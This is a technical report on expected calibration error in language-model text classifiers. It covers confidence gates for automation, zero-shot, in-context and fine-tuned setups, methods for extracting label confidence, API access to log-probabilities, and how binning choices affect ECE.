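# Expected calibration error in language-model classifiers: zero-shot, in-context and fine-tuned

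## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be reliable

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or "refund", "delivery" or "password" for a message to a shop. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can do this from a written instruction alone. It can also give a probability for the label it picks, and people who rely on the labels would like that probability to match how often such labels are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a standard measure of how far apart the two are.

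Suppose a shop uses a language model to sort 1,000 customer messages a day. When the probability of the chosen label is above 0.9, the shop's software acts on it without human review, for example by starting a refund or resetting a password. Staff handle the rest. On an average day, 600 messages clear the threshold. If the probabilities match how often the labels are right, fewer than 60 of those 600 labels are wrong, and the shop may have chosen 0.9 because it could accept that many errors. But if only 75% of the labels above 0.9 are right, the software acts on 150 wrong labels a day, more than two and a half times what the shop planned for.

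Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, call such a threshold a gate. Without one, an organisation must either act on every answer, errors included, or pay people to check them all. The idea is older than language models. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wanted a network that diagnoses disease to hand over to doctors when its probability is low. Gates do go wrong in roughly the way the shop's does. Jothi (2026), in *Beveridge*, a company paper about its own models, tested one of them on customer-support messages, a domain outside its training. The model gave 98.8% of its answers a probability of at least 0.8, so a gate at 0.8 would have stopped almost none of them. Of the answers that would have passed, 88.3% were right. The average gap between probability and accuracy was about ten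 points.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label it predicts. If a model gives a review a probability of 0.83 for Positive and 0.17 for Negative, it predicts Positive with confidence 0.83.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the illustration that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should include 80 right ones. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

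P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The probability here is taken over the texts that the classifier meets and their true labels. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions together, and one wrong label with confidence 0.8 does not prove that the classifier is miscalibrated. Calibration also depends on the texts, so a model that is well calibrated on last year's messages may not be once the shop starts selling something new. The condition concerns only the label that the classifier chose. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also give a stricter condition, which requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated, but they too compute ECE from the chosen label alone.

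Overconfidence means confidence above accuracy, and underconfidence means confidence below it. The shop's classifier is overconfident above 0.9. It could also be underconfident at lower levels, where staff would be checking labels that were mostly correct. Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence, but it wastes staff time. A second model in Jothi's paper gave only 14.0% of its answers a confidence of 0.8 or more on one test, although 97.1% of those answers were right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which compares human and machine labelling of qualitative data, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o never stated a confidence above 0.9, so a gate at that level would have sent all its labels to a person.

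ECE summarizes these gaps in one number. It sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

A classifier's calibration does not determine its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration either. Guo and colleagues found that a large image classifier from the 2010s was more accurate than a small one from the 1990s but much worse calibrated. However, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, later found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated.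 More accurate language models can also be worse calibrated. In Cook and Song (2026), *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, one configuration of Google's Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.19, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, in its best-calibrated configuration, had an accuracy of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.05.

A gate also needs discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Three invented classifiers show how discrimination differs from calibration. Each labels the shop's 1,000 messages and gets the same 800 right.

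| Classifier | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Acted on at 0.9 | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 for all 1,000 messages | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 for 600 messages (570 right), 0.575 for 400 (230 right) | 0 | 0.78 | 600 | 30 |
| C | 0.99 for B's 600 messages, 0.91 for B's 400 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 1,000 | 200 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless to the shop, because it gives every message the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Alves and Vermeersch give this case as an example of a score that carries no information. B has the same ECE as A but automates 600 messages with 30 errors. C ranks the messages exactly as B does, so it has the same AUROC as B, but its confidences are too high and every message passes the gate. A conversion table that replaces 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.91 with 0.575 would turn C into B. No such table can help A, because converting confidences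 one by one cannot separate messages that all have the same confidence.

A model that is usually wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is low throughout, as Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) warn in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Filtering answers by confidence may also discard many correct ones, even when the confidence score has a respectable AUROC. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, close to what the literature reports for factual questions. Using that score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers.

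### Four ways to set up the classifier

The reliability of a classifier's confidence may depend on how the language model was turned into a classifier. Setups can differ in what the prompt contains and in whether training has adjusted the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) for the task. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares four such setups. A small sentiment task from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) can illustrate them. The review to classify is "Amazing." Two other reviews already have labels: "Subpar acting." is Negative and "Beautiful film." is Positive.

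In the zero-shot setup, the prompt contains an instruction, such as "Decide whether the review is positive or negative," followed by the review "Amazing." This setup doesn't use the two labelled reviews or change the model's weights.

In-context learning (ICL) puts the labelled reviews into the prompt. The model processes "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", each with its label, and then "Amazing." without one. The weights still do not change, so the "learning" lasts only as long as the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this few-shot learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit. Both names are still in use.

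Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the labelled reviews as training material instead. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the right label becomes more probable after each review. The prompt for "Amazing." is the same as in the zero-shot setup, with no examples, but the weights have changed. Brown and colleagues say fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Li and colleagues use fewer, to imitate a user who has little labelled data.

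Supervised in-context learning (SICL) changes both the prompt and the weights. A single training step might present "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." with their labels, followed by a third review, and adjust the weights according to the probability the model assigned to the third review's label. At test time, the prompt again contains labelled examples before "Amazing.", as in ICL. The method comes from *MetaICL* (2021) and *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021). Both trained on a large collection of tasks to make the model better at learning a new task from examples. Li and colleagues use the same format but train on the same task they test, which makes their SICL similar to SFT.

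The four setups form a grid that varies the prompt and the weights. Moving from zero-shot to in-context learning changes only the prompt, and moving from zero-shot to supervised fine-tuning changes only the weights. If the gap between confidence and accuracy grows in only one of these moves, that is some evidence that the change made in that move is the cause.

### Words with two meanings

Most language models in current use have already been through instruction tuning, so the weights in a "zero-shot" classifier have usually been fine-tuned. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took a model with 137 billion weights and trained it further on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions, such as a question about whether a film review is positive or negative. The resulting model,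 FLAN, became better at following instructions for kinds of task that were absent from this training. When an instruction-tuned model is called zero-shot, it therefore means that nobody has trained it for this particular classifier, though it may already have been trained on many examples of a similar task, such as classifying sentiment.

"Fine-tuned" has two meanings in work on calibration. Li and colleagues mean a model tuned on the task: they take Flan-T5, which is already instruction-tuned, and train it on labelled examples from the dataset they are studying. Zhang and colleagues mean a model tuned into a general assistant. Their fine-tuned models are Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat, which were made by further training Meta's LLaMA models on instructions, dialogues or human preferences, and none was trained specifically for the study's classification tasks. The two kinds of training have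 different data and aims, so evidence about the first applies to the second only by analogy. The claim that fine-tuning harms calibration could be true in one sense and false in the other. This report uses "SFT" only for training on the task, not for instruction tuning.

A dataset is called seen if it was in the model's earlier training data, and unseen otherwise. Li and colleagues, for example, count SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, as seen by Flan-T5. Wei and colleagues use "unseen" more strictly, for a dataset whose type of task was missing from instruction tuning. A new sentiment dataset would not qualify if the model had been tuned on another sentiment dataset.

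"Calibration" is the most misleading of these terms. Two well-known methods, Contextual Calibration and Batch Calibration, remove a model's preference for certain labels rather than align its confidence with its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, near its end, or common in ordinary text. To measure this bias, they replaced "Amazing." in the example above with "N/A", which has no sentiment. An unbiased model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%. Contextual Calibration divides the probability of each label by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative. Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives about 0.97 and 1.05, so the prediction changes to Negative.

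*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) estimates a model's bias toward particular labels from a batch of real, unlabelled texts. It averages the model's scores for each label over the batch, then subtracts that average from each text's score for that label.

Both methods are designed to flip labels. They aim first at accuracy, and their inventors judge them by how many labels come out right, so a classifier can have better labels after label-bias correction and still be overconfident about them. The conversion table that turned classifier C into classifier B, by contrast, left every label alone and changed only the confidence. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their goal is distinct from calibration in the statistical sense, and Zhang and colleagues, writing about statistical calibration, make the same distinction. Li and colleagues are less clear. They measure calibration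 by ECE, but in the same paper they recommend "model calibration" for seen datasets because of Batch Calibration's effect on task performance.

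## How a confidence is obtained from a language model

A language model does not output labels with probabilities attached. For any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It starts with a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The formula for this is the softmax:

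P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The evaluator has to decide which tokens count as each label and how to convert their probabilities into a confidence. These choices can change the confidence substantially without changing the predicted label, so ECE depends on both the model and the method used to obtain its confidences.

### Raw and rescaled probabilities

In the simplest case, every label is a single token. The prompt ends where the label should come, and the classifier looks up the probabilities of the label words at that point. For yes-or-no tasks, Zhang and colleagues take the larger of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the confidence.

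Suppose that after a film review the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, while all other tokens share the remaining 0.60. The predicted label is "positive", with a raw probability of 0.30. Many classifiers instead rescale the probabilities of the permitted labels to sum to one, which gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If 60% of the reviews with these same probabilities are positive, the classifier is underconfident by 30 percentage points using the raw probability and overconfident by 15 using the rescaled one.

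The rescaled figure is the probability of "positive" given that the next token is one of the two labels. It can't fall below 0.5 with two labels or 1/77 with 77 labels, whereas a raw probability can be arbitrarily small. Rescaling can also change the order in which a classifier ranks its predictions, so the choice affects discrimination as well as calibration. For example, a second review with 0.50 for "positive" and 0.40 for "negative" has a higher raw confidence than the first review (0.50 against 0.30) but a lower rescaled confidence (0.56 against 0.75).

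The more sensible reading depends on which tokens received the other 0.60. Some of it may be on tokens unrelated to sentiment. Cook and Song found that models sometimes began with a bullet point, "Answer:" or formatting marks, and it seems right to ignore the probability on such tokens. But some of it may be on "mixed", which indicates real doubt about the label, and rescaling discards that probability too.

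Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, argue that rescaling the permitted labels' probabilities to sum to 1 makes zero-shot classifiers overconfident, an effect they call renormalization bias. In their example, the model's own next word for a text would be "thrilling", but the permitted labels are Joy and Sadness. Rescaling discards the probability of "thrilling" and of every other related word. Joy can then get a probability close to 1, even if its original probability was low, because Sadness had almost none.

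The argument is plausible, but dropping related words can also lower confidence. Suppose 0.20 of the 0.60 in the film example belongs to "great". Counting "great" as positive gives 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83, so the 0.75 from ordinary rescaling was too low. If the 0.20 belongs to "awful" instead, the two labels tie at 0.50, and 0.75 was too high. Whether rescaling inflates confidence overall therefore has to be measured.

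Badhe and colleagues used a method called Semantic Softmax, which scores each label from the 50 most probable next tokens. It compares each token with each label by the cosine similarity of their vectors inside the model. When the similarity exceeds 0.8, the method multiplies the token's probability by the excess and adds the result to the label's score. It then divides each label's score by the total for all labels. They tested it with two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini, on GoEmotions, which sorts Reddit comments into 28 emotions, and on ambiguous comments from Civil Comments, which people had rated for toxicity.

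For Qwen, ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on GoEmotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on Civil Comments. For Phi, it fell from 0.395 to 0.092 on Civil Comments. AUROC also rose, for example from 0.784 to 0.882 for Qwen on Civil Comments. Scores for single comments moved closer to human opinion as well. People gave the comment "CNN haha can dish but can't take. Losers. Go away." an average toxicity rating of 0.52, while ordinary rescaling gave it 0.91 and Semantic Softmax gave it 0.64.

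These are large improvements, but they don't establish that rescaling caused the poor calibration. Semantic Softmax itself rescales over the labels in its last step, and Badhe and colleagues report no results for raw probabilities. In their check of the similarity threshold, using 50 tokens, ECE was 0.115 at a threshold of 0.80 and 0.184 at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The constant value suggests that no token except the labels qualified at 0.85 or above. The method is then almost the same as ordinary rescaling, except that it ignores any label outside the top 50. Yet 0.184 is less than half of any of the three ordinary-rescaling figures above. Badhe and colleagues don't name the model or dataset used in this check, so the comparison is loose, but related words may account for only part of the gain.

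### Labels of several tokens

Real label sets are rarely as simple as "positive" and "negative", and several labels may start with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of bank customer requests labelled card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. The first three labels start with the same token, so the first token alone cannot distinguish them.

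The usual solution for labels that span several tokens is a prefix tree, or trie. It merges the labels' shared beginnings, so that each path from the root to a leaf spells out one label. For the labels "card_arrived", "card_declined", "card_in_transit" and "cash_transferred", the root has two branches, "card" and "cash". After "card" the tree splits into "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". Only "_transit" can follow "_in", and only "_transferred" can follow "cash". The classifier runs the model at each fork, with the path so far appended to the prompt, and reads the probabilities of the permitted next tokens.

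Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "card" a probability of 0.90 as the first token and "cash" 0.05. After "card", it gives "_in" 0.80, "_arrived" 0.08 and "_declined" 0.02. After "card_in", it gives "_transit" practically 1.00, and after "cash", it gives "_transferred" 0.80. The remaining probability at each step goes to tokens that fit no label.

The most direct score for a label is the probability of its whole token sequence, which is the product of its token probabilities. For card_in_transit that is 0.90 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.72. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities), which is equivalent. The four labels score 0.72, 0.072, 0.018 and 0.04, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives card_in_transit a confidence of 0.85.

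Adding tokens can't raise a product of probabilities, so this score may put long labels at a disadvantage. Length normalisation is meant to compensate by dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens n, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For card_in_transit the mean is the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90, and for card_arrived it is the square root of 0.072, or about 0.27. After rescaling, card_in_transit has a confidence of only 0.60, because taking roots brings the labels' scores closer together. A milder version, which Google researchers devised for machine translation, divides by ((5 + n)/6)^0.6 instead and gives 0.82.

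Length normalisation can also overcompensate. The token "_transit" has no competitor, so its probability of 1.00 carries no information about the customer's request, but it still raises the average for card_in_transit. Cook and Song therefore propose scoring only the tokens at which labels diverge. This also reduces computation, removing 96% of the steps for a set of 77 banking labels split into tokens by Google's Gemma 4.

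Dhar and colleagues use a different rule. At each fork, where more than one token can continue a label, they divide each token's probability by the total for those tokens, then multiply the rescaled probabilities along each label's path. For card_in_transit, "card" gets 0.90 / 0.95 at the first fork and "_in" gets 0.80 / 0.90 at the second, so the label's probability is 0.84. A token with no competitor has a rescaled probability of 1 and doesn't change the product. The label probabilities sum to one without further normalization.

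| Scoring rule | Confidence in card_in_transit |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.85 |
| Summed, diverging tokens only | 0.84 |
| Length-normalised | 0.60 |
| Length-normalised, Google's version | 0.82 |
| Length-normalised, diverging tokens only | 0.65 |
| Rescaled at each fork and multiplied | 0.84 |

All six rules pick the same label from the same model output, but their confidence values differ. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would accept the label under four of the rules and send it to a person under the other two.

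Each label can be given a letter, so that the classifier compares the probabilities of single letters instead of full label names. The prompt lists options such as "A (alt.atheism)" and "B (comp.graphics)". This takes only one step per text, but the model must match the text to a label and the label to a letter in that step. Language models can also assign higher probability to particular letters regardless of what they stand for.

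### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and P(True)

All the methods so far need token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Two others need only the text that the model produces.

The first method is to prompt the model for a label and a confidence together, with the confidence given either as a percentage or on a verbal scale. Cook and Song's scale has five steps, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they convert to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They tried putting the confidence before the label and after it.

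The second method is to run the same prompt several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that give a label as its confidence. If seven of ten runs give "positive", the confidence is 0.7. The randomness depends on a setting called temperature, which divides every token's score before the softmax. At temperature 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Cook and Song drew ten samples at temperature 0.5, a value that earlier work had found best for estimating uncertainty. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities. In the film example, the ratio of "positive" to "negative" goes from 3:1 to 9:1, so about 90% of the samples that contain a label would be "positive", compared with a rescaled probability of 0.75 at temperature 1. Sampling at a low temperature therefore pushes confidence towards 1, whether or not the model's original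 probabilities were well calibrated.

P(True) combines questioning the model with reading its token probabilities. The model first produces a label. A second prompt shows it the original task with that label filled in and asks whether the label is correct, to be answered "True" or "False". The confidence is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The method requires token probabilities for only these two words, however long the labels are. It gives no probabilities for the labels that the model did not choose.

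### How the methods compare

Cook and Song compared these methods on eleven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have 1 to 32 billion weights. The five datasets cover fact-checking (FEVER, 3 labels), film reviews (SST-5, 5 labels), newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups, 20 labels), banking requests (Banking77, 77 labels) and requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150, 151 labels). Every classifier was zero-shot, and the models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning.

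The averages below leave out the two small Llama models, which were much less accurate than the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For the stated confidences in the table, the model gave its label first and then its confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
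|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, confidence set to 1 | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Ten samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Stated percentage | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on verbal scale | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Summed log-probability | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 | 0.227 |
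| Length-normalised, diverging tokens only | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |
| Rescaled at each fork and multiplied | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Single letters | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

The method strongly affects discrimination but hardly changes accuracy, except that single-letter answers lower accuracy by three to six points. Methods that use token probabilities have an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for sampling and stated confidence when the model writes out the full label. Single letters discriminate as well as full labels, and one single-letter version has the highest AUROC, 0.766.

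The methods rank differently on ECE. The verbal scale has the best average ECE, 0.150, and the best Brier score, but its AUROC is well below that of the probability-based methods. Asking for the confidence before the label gives a slightly worse ECE of 0.167. Cook and Song attribute the verbal scale's weak discrimination to its having only five possible values, which gives many right and wrong predictions the same confidence.

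The conversion to percentages may also make the verbal scale look better calibrated than it is. If a model answered "Very confident" every time on a dataset where 72% of its labels were right, its ECE would be only 0.08, because the conversion assigns "very" a value of 80%. The scale's lead over the best probability-based rule is also uncertain. In their significance tests, Cook and Song could not distinguish either the verbal scale or length normalisation over diverging tokens from the method with the best average rank on ECE.

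The best scoring rule also varies considerably between models, which averages hide. For Qwen 3.5 9B, summed log-probability gives an ECE of 0.138. Length normalisation over all tokens raises it to 0.328, while normalisation over only the diverging tokens lowers it to 0.053, the lowest figure for any model and method in the study. For Qwen 3 14B, switching from all tokens to only the diverging ones raises ECE from 0.118 to 0.223. This is likely because length normalisation lowers confidence, which helps a very overconfident model but can make a less overconfident one underconfident. A scoring rule chosen for its low ECE on one model may therefore not work as well on another.

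For Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, setting the confidence to 1 for every text gives an ECE of 0.199, and using the model's actual probabilities barely lowers it, to 0.192. Those probabilities must be close to 1 for almost every text, including most of the 20% that are labelled wrongly. Small differences between them still help separate correct labels from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.763. Sampling loses nearly all of this information because ten samples usually agree when the probabilities are so high, and the AUROC drops to 0.515. Asking Gemma for a verbal confidence after the label lowers the ECE to 0.107, but the AUROC is 0.673, below that of the probabilities.

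The scoring rule that gave Qwen 3.5 9B the lowest ECE in the study also gave it an AUROC of 0.793. With that rule, Qwen matched or beat on both measures Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for every label, though Jev was more accurate.

Cook and Song used one English prompt for each method and dataset, and one sampling setting, so a higher temperature or more samples might give better results than the table shows. They counted a missing or unreadable confidence as 100%, which penalises stated confidence, although the larger models rarely made such errors. Like Badhe and colleagues, they rescaled the probabilities over the labels in every method that scores labels by their token probabilities, so neither study shows how raw probabilities would have performed.

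### Which commercial interfaces return token probabilities

Users of open-weight models can see every token probability. Commercial models run on the provider's computers, and the provider decides how much of this information its API returns. For several newer models, the API returns less than it did for their predecessors.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none". This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so log-probabilities are unavailable for those two.

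Even where an interface returns log-probabilities, it may not return enough of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested the previous generation with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when a user asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reports that this was fixed for GPT-5.4. With only the chosen token, a user could read off the raw 0.30 for "positive" in the film example but could not compute the 0.75, which also requires the 0.10 for "negative". Another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities came back empty when a fixed output format was switched on, which a developer might use to keep the model to the permitted labels.

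Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. A second thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. According to J_Kvt, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. It is the only commercial model that Dhar and colleagues tested, partly, they say, because commercial interfaces expose limited log-probabilities.

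Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets Claude models accept requests written for OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty. It returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject temperatures below 1, so Cook and Song's procedure cannot be run on them at 0.5. This limit may matter little, since sampling at 1 avoids the sharpening that 0.5 introduces.

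Dhar and colleagues note that repeated sampling can in principle replace missing log-probabilities, but it needs many samples at each fork of the prefix tree, so the computation grows quickly. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, that leaves stated confidence as the option that needs little computation, though Cook and Song measured weaker discrimination with it.

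## How expected calibration error is computed and what a value can show

Once a classifier has attached a confidence to each label, an evaluator can compare the confidences with how often the labels are right. Perfect calibration requires accuracy to equal confidence at every level p, so a natural measure of miscalibration is the average distance between the two:

true calibration error = E[ |P(predicted label = true label | confidence = p) − p| ]

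Here E stands for the average over the classifier's confidences. A finite test set does not determine this number, because a confidence such as 0.8137 may occur only once. The observed accuracy at that confidence is then 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

ECE gets round the problem by pooling predictions with similar confidence into bins. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, introduced the measure in work on classifiers with two labels. Guo and colleagues applied it to classifiers with many labels by looking only at the label the classifier chose. For n predictions, of which n_m fall into bin m, the formula is

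ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the formula only estimates the true calibration error. The estimate can differ considerably from the true value.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 messages and its confidences take three values.

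| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.060. On average, confidence is six percentage points away from accuracy.

ECE ignores the direction of each gap. Keeping the signs gives 0.035 + 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.040, which is the mean confidence (0.81) minus the overall accuracy (0.77). This signed gap can be computed without bins, and it shows that the classifier is overconfident on average. The ECE and the signed gap together show how much of the error lies in each direction. Here overconfidence contributes 0.050 and underconfidence 0.010, which sum to the ECE and differ by the signed gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the true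 calibration error splits exactly in the same way. A paper that reports only ECE does not show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident on average, and the remedy depends on which it is.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have all its points on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The 100 predictions give three points. Those at (0.95, 0.88) and (0.75, 0.70) lie below the diagonal, which means overconfidence, and the one at (0.55, 0.60) lies above it. ECE is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

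The diagram doesn't show those weights, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a bin with five predictions can look as important as one with five hundred. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 metrics, adds error bars to each point and recommends placing the point at the bin's mean confidence rather than at the bin's centre. The placement matters for language models because their confidences are often close to 1. If every prediction in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has a confidence of about 0.99 and 95% are right, a point drawn at the centre would sit on the diagonal and hide a gap of about four percentage points.

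In the example, the standard errors of the three accuracies are about 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11. Every point is within two standard errors of the diagonal, so 100 predictions are too few to show that this classifier is miscalibrated.

### Choosing the bins

Bins can be equal-width, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, or equal-size, each holding the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins, which Guo and colleagues used, as the most popular version. Ten bins are also common, and the number of bins can affect the result.

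The number of bins can change the ECE of a fixed set of predictions. For example, half of a classifier's 200 predictions might have confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.98, and the other half confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.92. The true gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.06 in both halves. Ten equal-width bins put all 200 predictions in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. With 15 equal-width bins, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.06, because a bin boundary at 0.933 separates the two halves.

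Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that such cancellation can only lower the calibration error: with unlimited data, a binned value never exceeds the true one. The loss can be extreme. For any choice of bins they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error at least 0.49. They also found cancellation in practice, with an image classifier whose confidences they had already corrected. On 25,000 test images, 15 bins put its calibration error at about 0.02, while finer bins showed it to be at least twice that. (Their main measure averages squared gaps and takes the root, but they report the same pattern for ECE.)

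Equal-width bins work poorly for language models. With two labels, a rescaled confidence can't fall below 0.5, so apart from exact ties, only five of ten bins, or eight of 15, can contain predictions. If nearly all confidences are above 0.9, as they seem to be for Gemma 4 31B in Cook and Song's study, nearly all predictions fall into one of ten equal-width bins, and ECE reduces to the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Equal-size bins divide the crowded region more finely. In simulations with realistic confidences, Roelofs and colleagues found that they also gave estimates closer to the true error. They work less well when many predictions share the same confidence, as on a five-step verbal scale, because the bin boundaries arbitrarily separate predictions with equal confidence. Using one bin for each distinct confidence value avoids this.

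### The labels that the classifier did not choose

The ECE described so far uses only the top label, while class-wise ECE repeats the calculation for every label. For Positive, it groups all texts by their probability of Positive, whether or not the classifier chose that label, and compares these probabilities with the share of texts that are positive. It then averages the results over the labels. Lane notes that this is a stricter requirement because errors on different labels can no longer cancel.

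A sentiment classifier can be biased against one label and still have a top-label ECE of zero. For example, it might give every prediction a confidence of 0.8 and predict Positive and Negative equally often, with 90% of its Positive predictions and 70% of its Negative predictions correct. Its overall accuracy is 0.8, which matches its confidence, so top-label ECE is zero. But class-wise ECE is 0.10, because 90% of the texts given a 0.8 probability of Positive are positive, as are 30% of those given a probability of 0.2. The classifier underestimates the probability of Positive by 0.1 in both groups, which is the kind of bias that label-bias correction is meant to remove.

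Kumar and colleagues use a medical example to argue for the stricter measure. If a system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, the 10% should be reliable too, even though it isn't the top prediction.

With many labels, however, class-wise ECE is hard to interpret. For any single text, the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth add up to at most 2, with at most 1 from the true label and at most 1 from the others combined. The average over K labels therefore cannot exceed 2/K. For the 77 types of banking request, that limit is 0.026, so a class-wise ECE of 0.02 would look excellent but be close to the worst possible score.

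### Sampling error

ECE is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Random variation in each bin's accuracy makes ECE too high, and this is often the bigger problem on the small test sets common in language-model research.

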